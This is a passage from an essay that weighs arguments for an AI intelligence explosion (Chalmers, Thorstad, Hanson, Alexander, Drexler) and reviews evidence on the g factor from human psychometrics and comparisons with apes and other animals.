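Chalmers gives two versions of the argument. In the first he assumes, for simplicity, that every system has a measurable intelligence. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond that of the most intelligent human as that human's is beyond a mouse's. His crucial assumption is the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this thesis is false, the gains in intelligence may shrink from one generation of systems to the next until progress levels off.

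In the second version he drops intelligence altogether. Let G be some ability that systems can have to different degrees, such as programming ability, and let H be another ability that people care about, such as skill at a particular kind of reasoning. Write G′ for a system's ability to create systems with G, measured by the highest level of G that it can produce. G is self-amplifying if humans can build a system with more G than they have themselves, and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G from then on:

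G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

for any two systems a and b in the line of descent, where a has more G than b. Chalmers then needs only two premises. One is that G is self-amplifying. The other is that G "loosely tracks" H, which means that for any level of H, there is some level of G high enough to guarantee it. He concludes that both G and H will rise far beyond human levels unless something stops designers from using their abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

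Suppose people have 1 unit of programming ability and can build an AI with 1.1 units. Because the AI is also at least 10 percent better than people at creating programmers, it can build a system with 1.21 units, and the nth system has 1.1^n units. Programming ability first exceeds 100 units in the 49th generation. If a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G, H increases a hundredfold by the 73rd generation.

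This version works even if general intelligence does not exist, and it passes the substitution test because it names G and H separately from the start. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) follows Chalmers in calling the dispute about whether g exists a "red herring". That is right about the loop, but the dispute is partly about whether different abilities go together, which matters for the premise that G tracks H. Chalmers admits that abilities which correlate in humans may not correlate in artificial systems. Even a perfect correlation among living people would be the wrong kind of evidence, because the premise is about how H changes as G rises across a line of machines.

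Chalmers weakens the premise in two ways. The link has to hold only for some type of system that designers can keep building. G also doesn't have to track H itself if it tracks the ability to create systems with H. An AI that is very good at designing other AIs might know nothing about medicine but still build a separate system that knows a lot about it. Chalmers's own example is happiness, which seems unlikely to rise with a designer's skill, although the ability to create happy beings might.

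However, loose tracking is so weak that it can be true without mattering in practice. Suppose H grows only with the logarithm of G, so that H is 2 when G is 100 and 3 when G is 1,000. Every level of H is still within reach, as the premise requires, but raising H from 2 to 20 would take 435 generations, each improving G by 10 percent. Anyone who predicts a large change in H within a few years has to show how strongly G and H are linked.

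Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might decide not to build successors.

### Whether the gains shrink

Chalmers's argument depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, for which he offers little direct evidence. He writes that even among humans, a fairly small difference in design capacity, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance.

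In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionality would hold over many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that it "equivocates between intelligence and design capacities". Many of Turing's contemporaries, Thorstad suggests, were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. The substitution test is meant to catch this error. Chalmers could restate the example purely in terms of design capacity, but then it's unclear whether Turing's machines had any, or whether the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

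Thorstad's broader case doesn't depend on doubts about general intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that the concept makes sense and that AI may approach the human level. He objects to the claim that growth will then keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead.

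The first is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) that companies spent on research. By the 2000s they approved less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen. AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them.

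Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. Physical constraints matter too, since transistors are already close to the size of atoms and new factories cost billions of dollars. Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

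Defenders of the intelligence explosion have answers to most of these objections, though not always in direct reply to Thorstad. Falling research productivity doesn't stop progress if research effort rises fast enough. Chipmakers sustained progress for decades by hiring more people and spending more money, while an AI industry could run more AI researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. It argues that once the two are comparable in size, research effort would grow fast enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. This is compatible with Thorstad's point about productivity, which concerns the output from a given amount of effort. The outcome depends on whether effort rises faster than productivity falls, and recent growth models don't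 settle that question. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gets a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulations, while Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that growth toward infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than economic models had suggested.

Bottlenecks and physical limits mainly affect where growth ends. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human minds are near the limit of what physics allows, and a tenfold speedup in research would still be an enormous change. The argument from linear gains depends partly on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, every 100 points gained multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.8, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

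Thorstad disputes only some versions of the argument, and he sets aside weaker economic claims as worth serious consideration. His objections are much stronger against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude than against a few rounds of rapid improvement.

 His objections tell most strongly against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude, and much less against a few rounds of rapid improvement.

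AI researchers are divided about the loop. In a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they rated how likely they found this argument to be "broadly correct": if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Twelve percent of respondents chose "quite likely", 17 percent "likely", 21 percent "about even", 24 percent "unlikely" and 26 percent "quite unlikely". According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which gives the full wording, the median answer has been a chance of 41 to 60 percent in all three surveys since 2016. Between 232 and 386 people answered the question each time.

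The question assumes that AI already does nearly all research, so the answers concern steps 3 and 4 and are little evidence about whether anyone will reach that point. It doesn't mention general intelligence. A tenfold acceleration over five years is also not a fast takeoff. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines outperforming human workers at every task, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years.

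### Whether one ability brings others

Even if research ability did grow explosively, step 5 would still need a link to other abilities. The economist Robin Hanson attacked this link in 2011 with a parody. In it, someone discovers the first good theory of "betterness" and uses it to get better at work, health and making friends, and also at improving the theory. After a few rounds, this person can run a better business, raise a better army and conquer the world. Nobody worries about a betterness explosion, because "better" covers many separate qualities and no theory improves them all. Hanson thinks that "intelligent" is a similar word. In his view, a mind is good at many tasks because it has many good parts, and people improve it as they improve a city, by getting thousands of details right. He accepted that removing a handicap, such as a drug that clouds the mind, can improve many abilities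 together.

Hanson's view is compatible with the g factor. If most mental tasks use many parts of the mind, people's scores will correlate even when the parts vary independently. Two tasks that each depend equally on six parts, three of them shared, would correlate at 0.5. So a positive manifold doesn't show that an engineer could raise every score by improving one thing.

He also accepts that machines will eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, and that the world economy might then grow much faster. But he finds it implausible that there will be a local explosion, in which one small project goes within weeks from being weaker than a single person to being stronger than the rest of the world. If better software helps people write better software, it helps the project's competitors as well.

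Critics of the parody replied that an AI wouldn't need a grand theory, because it could copy one of its own components, change the copy, keep it if it worked better, and repeat this far faster than evolution can. This is a fair answer to Hanson's demand for a theory, but it doesn't show that improving one component would improve many abilities.

The blogger Scott Alexander took up that problem in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), which answers the complaint that explosion arguments treat intelligence as a mysterious essence. He argues that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and almost any other test of strength. "Strength" is a useful word even though there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger.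 Alexander says intelligence is similar, because verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, nearly as closely as the grip strength of a person's two hands (0.76).

Those figures justify using the word about people, but Hanson can still explain the correlations without a single cause. Several of the causes that Alexander lists, such as schooling, nutrition and exposure to lead, also have no obvious counterpart in machines. Alexander's evidence from AI is more relevant. For decades, researchers tried to build expert knowledge of language or vision into their programs, and they kept getting worse results than people who gave a general learning system more data and computing power. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the bitter lesson. GPT-4 is better than GPT-2 at both mathematics and verbal tests, although nobody improved the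 two abilities separately. Developers have therefore found at least one way to raise many abilities together, which Hanson thought very hard to do. Whether an AI that gets better at research also gets better at other things is a separate question. Experiments that train a model on one task and test it on others address that question more directly.

Alexander illustrates an intelligence explosion with a box of steroids that has a very tight lid. Only a strong person can open it, and that person can then use the steroids to become even stronger. In Chalmers's terms, G is the strength needed to open the lid, and H could be the strength of the person's legs. The legs get stronger because steroids act on all muscles, not because opening lids exercises them. The AI equivalent of the steroids would be a research discovery that improves learning in general. A discovery that improves only the writing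 of AI code would be like a drug that strengthens only the hands. Alexander says his example shows only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

### Automated research without a general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, described in 2019 how the loop could run without any single AI having cross-domain ability. He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited job. Some would translate, drive or design molecules. Others would develop AI by proposing designs, building and testing systems, monitoring them in use and upgrading them. In this account, doing a task well and learning to do it well are separate services, and AI would improve AI without any one system having to improve itself.

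If Drexler is right, research ability could grow very fast without belonging to any single system, and the collection of services could come to cover nearly every domain because the development services keep adding to it. Step 5 would then be true of the collection as a whole but not of any single service. This matters for safety because a translation service with no wider abilities or aims is poorly equipped to take over anything. Rapid automated research would also not be evidence of a general agent.

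Critics mostly accepted that this could happen for a while, but doubted that it would last. In their experience, a system trained to do a whole job tends to outperform one assembled from separate parts. Many services would need similar abilities, so merging them would save effort. Combining services to handle a new problem also seems to require a broad understanding of the world. And people would have to check how the work was divided, which could delay a cancer cure by anything from hours to months. These are reasons to expect developers to find general agents more useful, but they don't show that automated AI research requires a general agent.

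### General intelligence as a threshold

Some alignment researchers believe abilities are much more tightly linked, because they think a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. They compare it to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A programming language can't be 80 percent Turing-complete. Similarly, they argue, a mind either can form new concepts for any subject and plan with them, or is limited to the methods it already has.

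On this view, an AI that has either research ability or cross-domain ability will soon have the other. Inventing a new field of mathematics uses the same mental machinery as working out how to deceive someone, so an AI capable of truly original research could also learn skills in other domains, and step 5 needs no separate support. The view also predicts that an AI would improve gradually as training gave it more methods, then suddenly much faster once it could invent its own. This jump might come some time after the machinery is in place, as humans lived by hunting and gathering for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size.

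Other researchers doubted nearly every part of this in the discussion that followed. Some very simple systems are Turing complete, and computers have been for decades, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a dramatic change at a high level of ability. If there is a jump, it could end at or below the human level, where people could still study the system safely. AI also already helps researchers build better AI, and it isn't clear why a new feedback loop would be so much more powerful than this one.

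One commenter suggested how a threshold could exist without an abrupt start. Suppose each idea leads on average to r further ideas. One idea then leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), counting itself. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it becomes infinite at the threshold, when r reaches 1. If r rose steadily, the total would grow faster and faster as r approached 1, so anyone measuring the gains would have some warning.

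The threshold view is hard to test, because its supporters think that a weak general intelligence would look like a capable system that lacks general intelligence. One proposal is to train an AI on everything people knew up to a certain year and see whether it can make the discoveries that came next. A supporter objected that if the test covered a short period, the AI might succeed just by combining known ideas, and if it covered a long one, most humans would fail too. Some period in between might work, but the supporter saw no clear way to choose it. Without a working test, the threshold view gives step 5 little support.

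Alignment writers who give general intelligence a central role concede that it is separate from rapid gains in capability. An AI could far surpass humans by running much faster and on many more computers, even if its way of thinking is no more general than theirs. Belief in general intelligence and belief in rapid gains do tend to go together, because the more subproblems different domains share, the more an AI gains everywhere by getting better at them. But someone who thinks that domains share very little could still expect an intelligence explosion. An AI with a specialized talent for programming might add new specialized abilities to itself one after another, far more easily than humans, whose brains can't grow a new region for each new subject.

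## What human test scores show about the g factor

People who expect an AI to gain many abilities together assume that different domains share much of the same mental work. Human test scores look like evidence for this, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists agree about that pattern but not about its cause. The cause matters for AI because, depending on which explanation is right, improving one component of a mind might raise every ability or only a few.

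### Extracting the factor

Suppose psychologists give a thousand people tests of vocabulary, number series and mental rotation. Vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with number series and at 0.48 with rotation, and number series correlates at 0.42 with rotation. If a single factor lies behind all three figures, each one is the product of two loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third cancels the other tests' loadings and leaves the square of vocabulary's:

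(0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

The loading of vocabulary is therefore 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for rotation.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the spread of people's scores around the average) that the factor accounts for. Here g accounts for 64 percent of the variance in vocabulary, 49 percent in number series and 36 percent in rotation. The rest comes from skills that only one test requires, and from luck and other measurement error.

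A correlation must be squared to give the share of variance predicted, and people often forget to do this. In Spearman's table, French and English marks correlate at 0.67, so English marks predict 0.67², or about 45 percent, of the variance in French marks. One introduction to general intelligence for readers interested in AI alignment gives 67 percent, the unsquared correlation.

Nobody observes g directly, so analysts estimate a person's g from a weighted sum of test scores, giving more weight to tests with higher loadings. With these three tests, the best weighted sum correlates with g at about 0.88, and adding tests would improve the estimate.

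With only three tests, a single factor has three loadings to fit three correlations, so a good fit is unsurprising. Ten tests have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, and a single factor can easily fail to reproduce them. For example, if reading comprehension has a loading of 0.7 and vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, their correlation should be 0.56. Psychologists might well observe 0.75 instead, because both tests reward people who read a lot. Spearman's original theory failed on larger sets of data because it allowed only for g and skills specific to each test, not for skills shared by some of the tests.

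### The main findings

Hundreds of studies have found the positive manifold, and Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. When large samples of people take varied tests, g usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the total variance in their scores.

Psychologists added factors for groups of similar tests to account for the leftover correlations. The American psychologist John Carroll reanalyzed more than 400 sets of test data and in 1993 published the three-layer hierarchy that Hendrycks and colleagues later adapted for their definition of AGI. In such a hierarchy, a test is connected to g only through a broad ability in the middle layer. If vocabulary loads 0.9 on verbal ability and verbal ability loads 0.8 on g, vocabulary correlates with g at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

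Fluid reasoning, one of the broad abilities, is hard to tell apart from g. People use fluid reasoning to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge, and psychologists often test it with puzzles in which people complete a grid of shapes. Kovacs and Conway cite a review of 14 studies in which the correlation between fluid reasoning and g ranged from 0.93 to 1.

The general factor depends less on the choice of tests than one might expect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Wendy Johnson and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 between the general factors from independently designed batteries. The batteries have to be large and varied, because twenty vocabulary tests would also produce a strong factor, but it would mostly reflect vocabulary.

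The strength of g depends on who takes the tests. Spearman noticed that g accounts for more of the variance among people with low scores than among people with high scores, and later researchers found the same difference between countries. Age also affects how well test scores predict later ones. According to an article in The Psychologist, about half the variance in intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80, but tests in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18.

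The g factor predicts school performance better than it predicts other outcomes. Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples in 2015 and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and a general factor in national exam results at 16. The second correlation is higher partly because both variables are factors, which removes much of the measurement error.

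Psychologists long quoted a correlation of 0.51 between general ability and job performance, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31. Employers tend to hire people with higher scores, which narrows the range of scores among workers and weakens the correlation, so researchers adjust it upward. Sackett's group argued that earlier researchers had adjusted too much, often in studies where employers had not used the test to hire anyone. Some psychologists dispute the revision. If it is right, general ability accounts for about 10 percent of the variance in job performance instead of 26 percent. A test with that correlation is still useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants.

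### Why a large factor is weak evidence of a general ability

If all the correlations among a set of tests are positive, algebra guarantees a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. This factor will usually also look important. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor described 47 percent of the variance. When he kept the correlations between 0 and 0.5, the average was 29 percent, not far below the roughly one-third he considers typical of real intelligence tests.

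If every pair of tests correlates at 0.45, every loading is √0.45, and the factor accounts for 45 percent of the variance. The usual figure of 40 to 50 percent therefore mostly restates how strongly the tests correlate. Shalizi also analyzed ten features of car models. The main factor rose with price, weight, length, horsepower and nearly everything else except gas mileage, so it corresponded to the car's size. Size is a reasonable summary of these features, but no single part of a car makes it long, heavy and expensive.

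Psychologists still have to explain the positive manifold, because the correlations could have been zero or negative. Kovacs and Conway point out that the data support the claim that someone who outscores most people on vocabulary will probably outscore most people on mental rotation, but not the further claim that the person used the same general ability for both tests.

The simplest explanation of g is that a single property of the brain affects performance on all mental tests. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, Arthur Jensen proposed the speed of mental operations, and others have proposed the efficiency with which nerve cells transmit signals. But nobody has found a property that varies between people as g does. The condition of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, is a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10 percent of the variance in g. Performance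 on very simple mental tasks, such as reacting quickly to a light, rarely correlates with IQ above 0.3. Several such properties might together explain g, but g would then be an index of several causes.

### Thomson's sampling model

Robin Hanson's view that a good mind has many good parts resembles an idea that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson published in 1916. Thomson used dice to show that tests can correlate even if people have no general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent elements, so that a person who is strong in one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. If each test draws on 500 of them at random, any two tests will share about 250 elements, and people's scores on the two tests will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5.

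More generally, suppose that there are N elements and that two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of them. The expected correlation is

p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂),

so each test behaves as if it had a loading of √p. Tests that drew on 64, 49 and 36 percent of the elements would correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Those are exactly the figures in the example of vocabulary, number series and rotation, and nobody looking at the table could tell which process had produced it.

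The model can also explain why different batteries give nearly the same g. If all tests draw at random on one pool of elements, tests from two different batteries will correlate about as strongly as tests from the same battery, and the two general factors will be almost identical.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's elements are already small pieces of general ability, because any of them can help with any test. He also argues that the fraction of elements a test uses is just its g loading under another name, and that the model doesn't explain how a mind divides a problem among hundreds of elements and combines the results. Thomson pursued the idea persistently, and for one version with 12 elements he had more than a million correlations calculated by hand.

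Tredoux is right that the model is a poor account of how anyone solves a problem. But his first point doesn't show that the model has a single cause behind the scores. The sum of a person's strengths in all 1,000 elements will predict every test, but no single thing inside the person sets that sum. Someone who strengthened one element would do slightly better on the half of the tests that use it and no better on the others.

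Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised empirical objections to the model. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although the model seems to require that tests with high loadings draw on many elements. Repeating digits forward and repeating them backward look like nearly the same task but correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare others, but if the elements were scattered at random through the brain, any injury should affect almost every ability. These objections are strong evidence against purely random sampling but much weaker evidence against the broader idea that tests correlate because they share components, since those components could be clustered in the brain and some could matter far more than others.

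### Mutualism

Abilities might also become correlated because they help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what teachers explain, which improves reasoning, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. The strength x of mental process i changes over time as

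dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other process j.

Here aᵢ sets the speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the level that the process would reach alone, given the brain resources available to it. Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

so each process ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the rest.

The psychologists simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. When the processes had independent limits and didn't interact, their final levels were uncorrelated. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as they might if a single cause affected them all, a general factor appeared. In the third simulation, the limits were independent, but every process helped every other with a strength of 0.05. The final levels again correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well.

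In the equation for the final levels, a typical process with an average limit of 3 and fifteen helpers settles at x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x, which gives 12. If one person's limit for one process is a unit higher, the final level of that process rises by 1.14 units and that of each of the other fifteen by 0.19. Because small independent advantages raise every process in this way, the correlation between any two processes is 0.51. Two people could have the same high overall score, one because of an excellent memory and the other because of a talent for language.

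When van der Maas and colleagues made up to about a fifth of the interactions in their model harmful, the average correlation stayed roughly the same. When they made processes help closely related processes more than distantly related ones, the simulated scores formed a hierarchy like Carroll's. The model also explains why early childhood scores predict so little, since the processes start out uncorrelated and need time to affect one another.

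### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea of shared components but drop random sampling. In their theory, each test item requires some specialized processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress tempting wrong answers. Different tests use different specialized processes, but nearly all of them use executive ones. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 8 with 16. If the options are 9, 12, 14 and 20, they have to suppress that answer and find another rule (add 2, then 4, then 6), which gives 14. A verbal puzzle might require the same kind of self-control.

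A strength in one domain can't make up for a weakness in another. A person who fails to keep track of the instructions will get the item wrong however good their vocabulary is. Kovacs and Conway therefore multiply the chances of success in the different domains. Suppose one person has a 60 percent chance of managing the verbal part of an item and another has a 90 percent chance. If both have a 95 percent chance of managing the executive part, they succeed 57 and 86 percent of the time, and the difference in verbal skill is obvious. If both have only a 30 percent chance on the executive part, they succeed 18 and 27 percent of the time. Weak executive ability makes the verbal difference much harder to see, and it lowers both people's spatial scores too.

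This bottleneck would explain why tests correlate more strongly among people with low scores. It also fits experiments by the neuroscientist John Duncan, who asked people to watch one of two streams of letters and digits and to switch sides when they saw a certain sign. People with fluid IQs below 85 almost always failed to follow the sign, while people above 100 rarely failed. Those who failed could repeat the instruction correctly afterward, so they had understood it. And tests of working memory, which require holding information in mind while doing something else, correlate with fluid intelligence at up to 0.8, far above the 0.3 typical of simple tasks.

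One weakness of the theory is that psychologists infer executive processes partly from the same kinds of test that the processes are supposed to explain. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to Kovacs and Conway, questions whether processes inferred this way correspond to anything in the brain and can serve as an explanation.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Finding out which model of the g factor is right will take other kinds of data than correlations between test scores. *Measuring mental capacity* finds Thomson's model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two describe very different brains. The third simulation by van der Maas and colleagues is likewise equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings.

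*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* analyzes data from 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single g or one in which reasoning builds up knowledge. This is the most direct support for mutualism, but the study covers only two abilities and was observational, so a third influence, such as a good school, might have affected both.

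Brain injuries are more informative about whether there is a single general ability. Some patients lose spatial skills and keep verbal ones, and others the reverse, which is hard to explain if both depend entirely on the same ability. A defender of g can reply that the injuries damaged specific abilities lower in the hierarchy. But in one study that Kovacs and Conway describe, damage to certain frontal and parietal areas reduced fluid IQ 6.5 times as much as the same amount of damage elsewhere. Each of those areas contributed separately, as one would expect if fluid intelligence depended on several widely used processes rather than one.

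Genetic data point partly the other way. *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits* finds that many genetic influences are shared across different mental tests. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Fuerst (2025), in *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective*, used genetic scores from four large samples to test whether genes affect test results through g or affect each test separately. A model with both routes fit best, with g carrying between 31 and 81 percent of the genetic effect, a very wide range. None of the three models included abilities that help one another. A gene would also affect many tests if it improved one widely used process or an ability that helps others grow.

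The best test would be to change one component and see what else changes, because the explanations imply different results. Researchers try to do this in studies of practice and schooling.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | What improving one component would do |
|---|---|---|
| One common cause | A single property affects all mental work | Improving that property raises every score, in proportion to its loading |
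| Thomson's sampling | Tests share many small independent elements | Slightly raises the tests that use the element |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Raises that ability most and the others gradually, while they are still developing |
| Process overlap | Most tests use the same executive processes | Raises many scores if the component is an executive process that was holding people back; otherwise only a few |

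These explanations can all be partly true, and Kovacs and Conway leave room in their own model for white matter and mutualism. The evidence against one general ability that people use for every task is fairly strong, but it is much weaker against a few influences that affect most of the brain.

### What g leaves out

Even a complete explanation of g would leave out the abilities that everyone shares, even essential ones. Kovacs and Conway describe a puzzle that requires noticing that triangles come in three colors. Color vision contributes nothing to differences in scores if everyone taking the test sees colors normally, but it might contribute a great deal if many of them had impaired color vision.

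Alignment writers are interested in abilities that people share, such as learning language, planning years ahead and building on one another's discoveries. These abilities could come from one mechanism or many. If everyone had the same mechanisms to the same degree, human test scores would look the same in either case.

The g factor also cannot measure progress, because correlations stay the same when everyone improves by the same amount. Average scores on grid puzzles that test fluid reasoning rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation during the twentieth century, while those in vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in fifty years. Psychologists discovered these gains by comparing people with earlier generations, since correlations within one generation could not have revealed them. Similarly, correlations between test scores across AI systems might be identical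 before and after all the systems became far more capable.

The IQ scale loses its meaning far below an extreme score like 900. If a publisher tests 2,000 people, only about three should score above 145, so there is almost no data on what a higher score involves. The g factor is also weaker among people with high scores, which is a reason to doubt that the usual correlations hold there.

Even an ordinary score is hard to interpret for a machine, because a test's g loading describes how its scores relate to scores on other tests in a particular population. Among people, repeating a list of digits backward has a higher g loading than repeating it forward, and someone who can reverse an unusually long list will probably do well on other tests. A few lines of code can reverse a list of a million digits but can't do any of the other tests.

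## What comparisons between humans and other animals show

Alignment writers who want evidence for cross-domain ability compare species, because human test scores can't reveal an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the two lineages separated around six million years ago. Chimpanzees use simple tools, such as stones for cracking nuts, but humans build nuclear reactors, prove theorems and send probes to Mars. Evolution can't have prepared humans for each of these tasks separately, so alignment writers infer that whatever changed in the human brain helps with a huge range of problems.

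Many of them also conclude that AI could progress quickly. If a modest change to an ape's brain made so much difference, a modest change to an AI system might too. Engineers can triple the computing power behind a system in months, whereas evolution took millions of years to triple the size of a brain. This conclusion needs more support than the claim about breadth, because a mind could become very broad gradually.

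### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel made comparisons of brains more exact by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, some 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, which is heavily involved in planning and language. Estimates for chimpanzees are about 28 billion in the whole brain and 6 to 7 billion in the cortex. Among primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to the mass of the brain, and humans fit the pattern. In rodents, neurons take up more space as brains get bigger, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

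The human brain therefore looks like an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale, which supports the premise that the biological change was modest. But the counts don't show that extra neurons caused the difference in ability. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. Counts of cortical neurons match people's ranking of species better than total counts do, but neither includes how the neurons connect. Size alone is also a poor guide to AI, since developers have tripled the computing power behind their models many times and no single tripling has opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

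### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If larger brains made humans better at mental work in general, young children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Each did 16 tasks over several days. In the physical tasks, they had to keep track of a reward as it moved, judge which of two amounts was larger, or use noise to work out which cup held food. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze, or recognize what a person was trying and failing to do.

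| Percent correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with one another, and that their results don't support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

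The tie on physical tasks is less exact than the averages suggest. One of the ten tasks was a single trial of using a stick to reach a reward, in which 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23 percent of the children. Without that task, the children would average 73 percent and the chimpanzees 68. Much of the social gap comes from copying a demonstrated solution, and without it the children's lead shrinks from 38 points to 20. So the children probably had a small advantage in physical tasks too, though their advantage in social tasks was still much larger. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might instead specialize in understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

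The tests may also be too coarse to detect important differences in ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* report that monkeys and ravens scored close to apes, although a raven's brain weighs only about 15 grams. If such different animals get similar scores, the tasks probably can't measure whatever allows an adult human to design a bridge. A defender of general intelligence can add that a better general learner's advantage takes years of learning to show. The results are good evidence against a uniform human advantage in early childhood, but they don't explain how adults get so far ahead.

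### General factors in animals

Researchers have looked for general factors in animals by giving several tasks to many members of one species, as psychologists do with people, or by comparing the average scores of many species. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call a factor among individuals g and a factor among species G. Either can exist without the other. For example, if every chimpanzee beat every lemur on every task, there would be a large G, even if chimpanzees who were good at mazes were no better than other chimpanzees at finding hidden food.

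In their review, the evidence for g is strongest in mice. The standard set of five tasks includes learning to avoid a shock, telling odors apart and finding the way through a maze. The main factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in scores. That sounds close to the human figure, but the usual method, principal component analysis, makes weak correlations look impressive. If k tasks all correlate at r, the main component's share is

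(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

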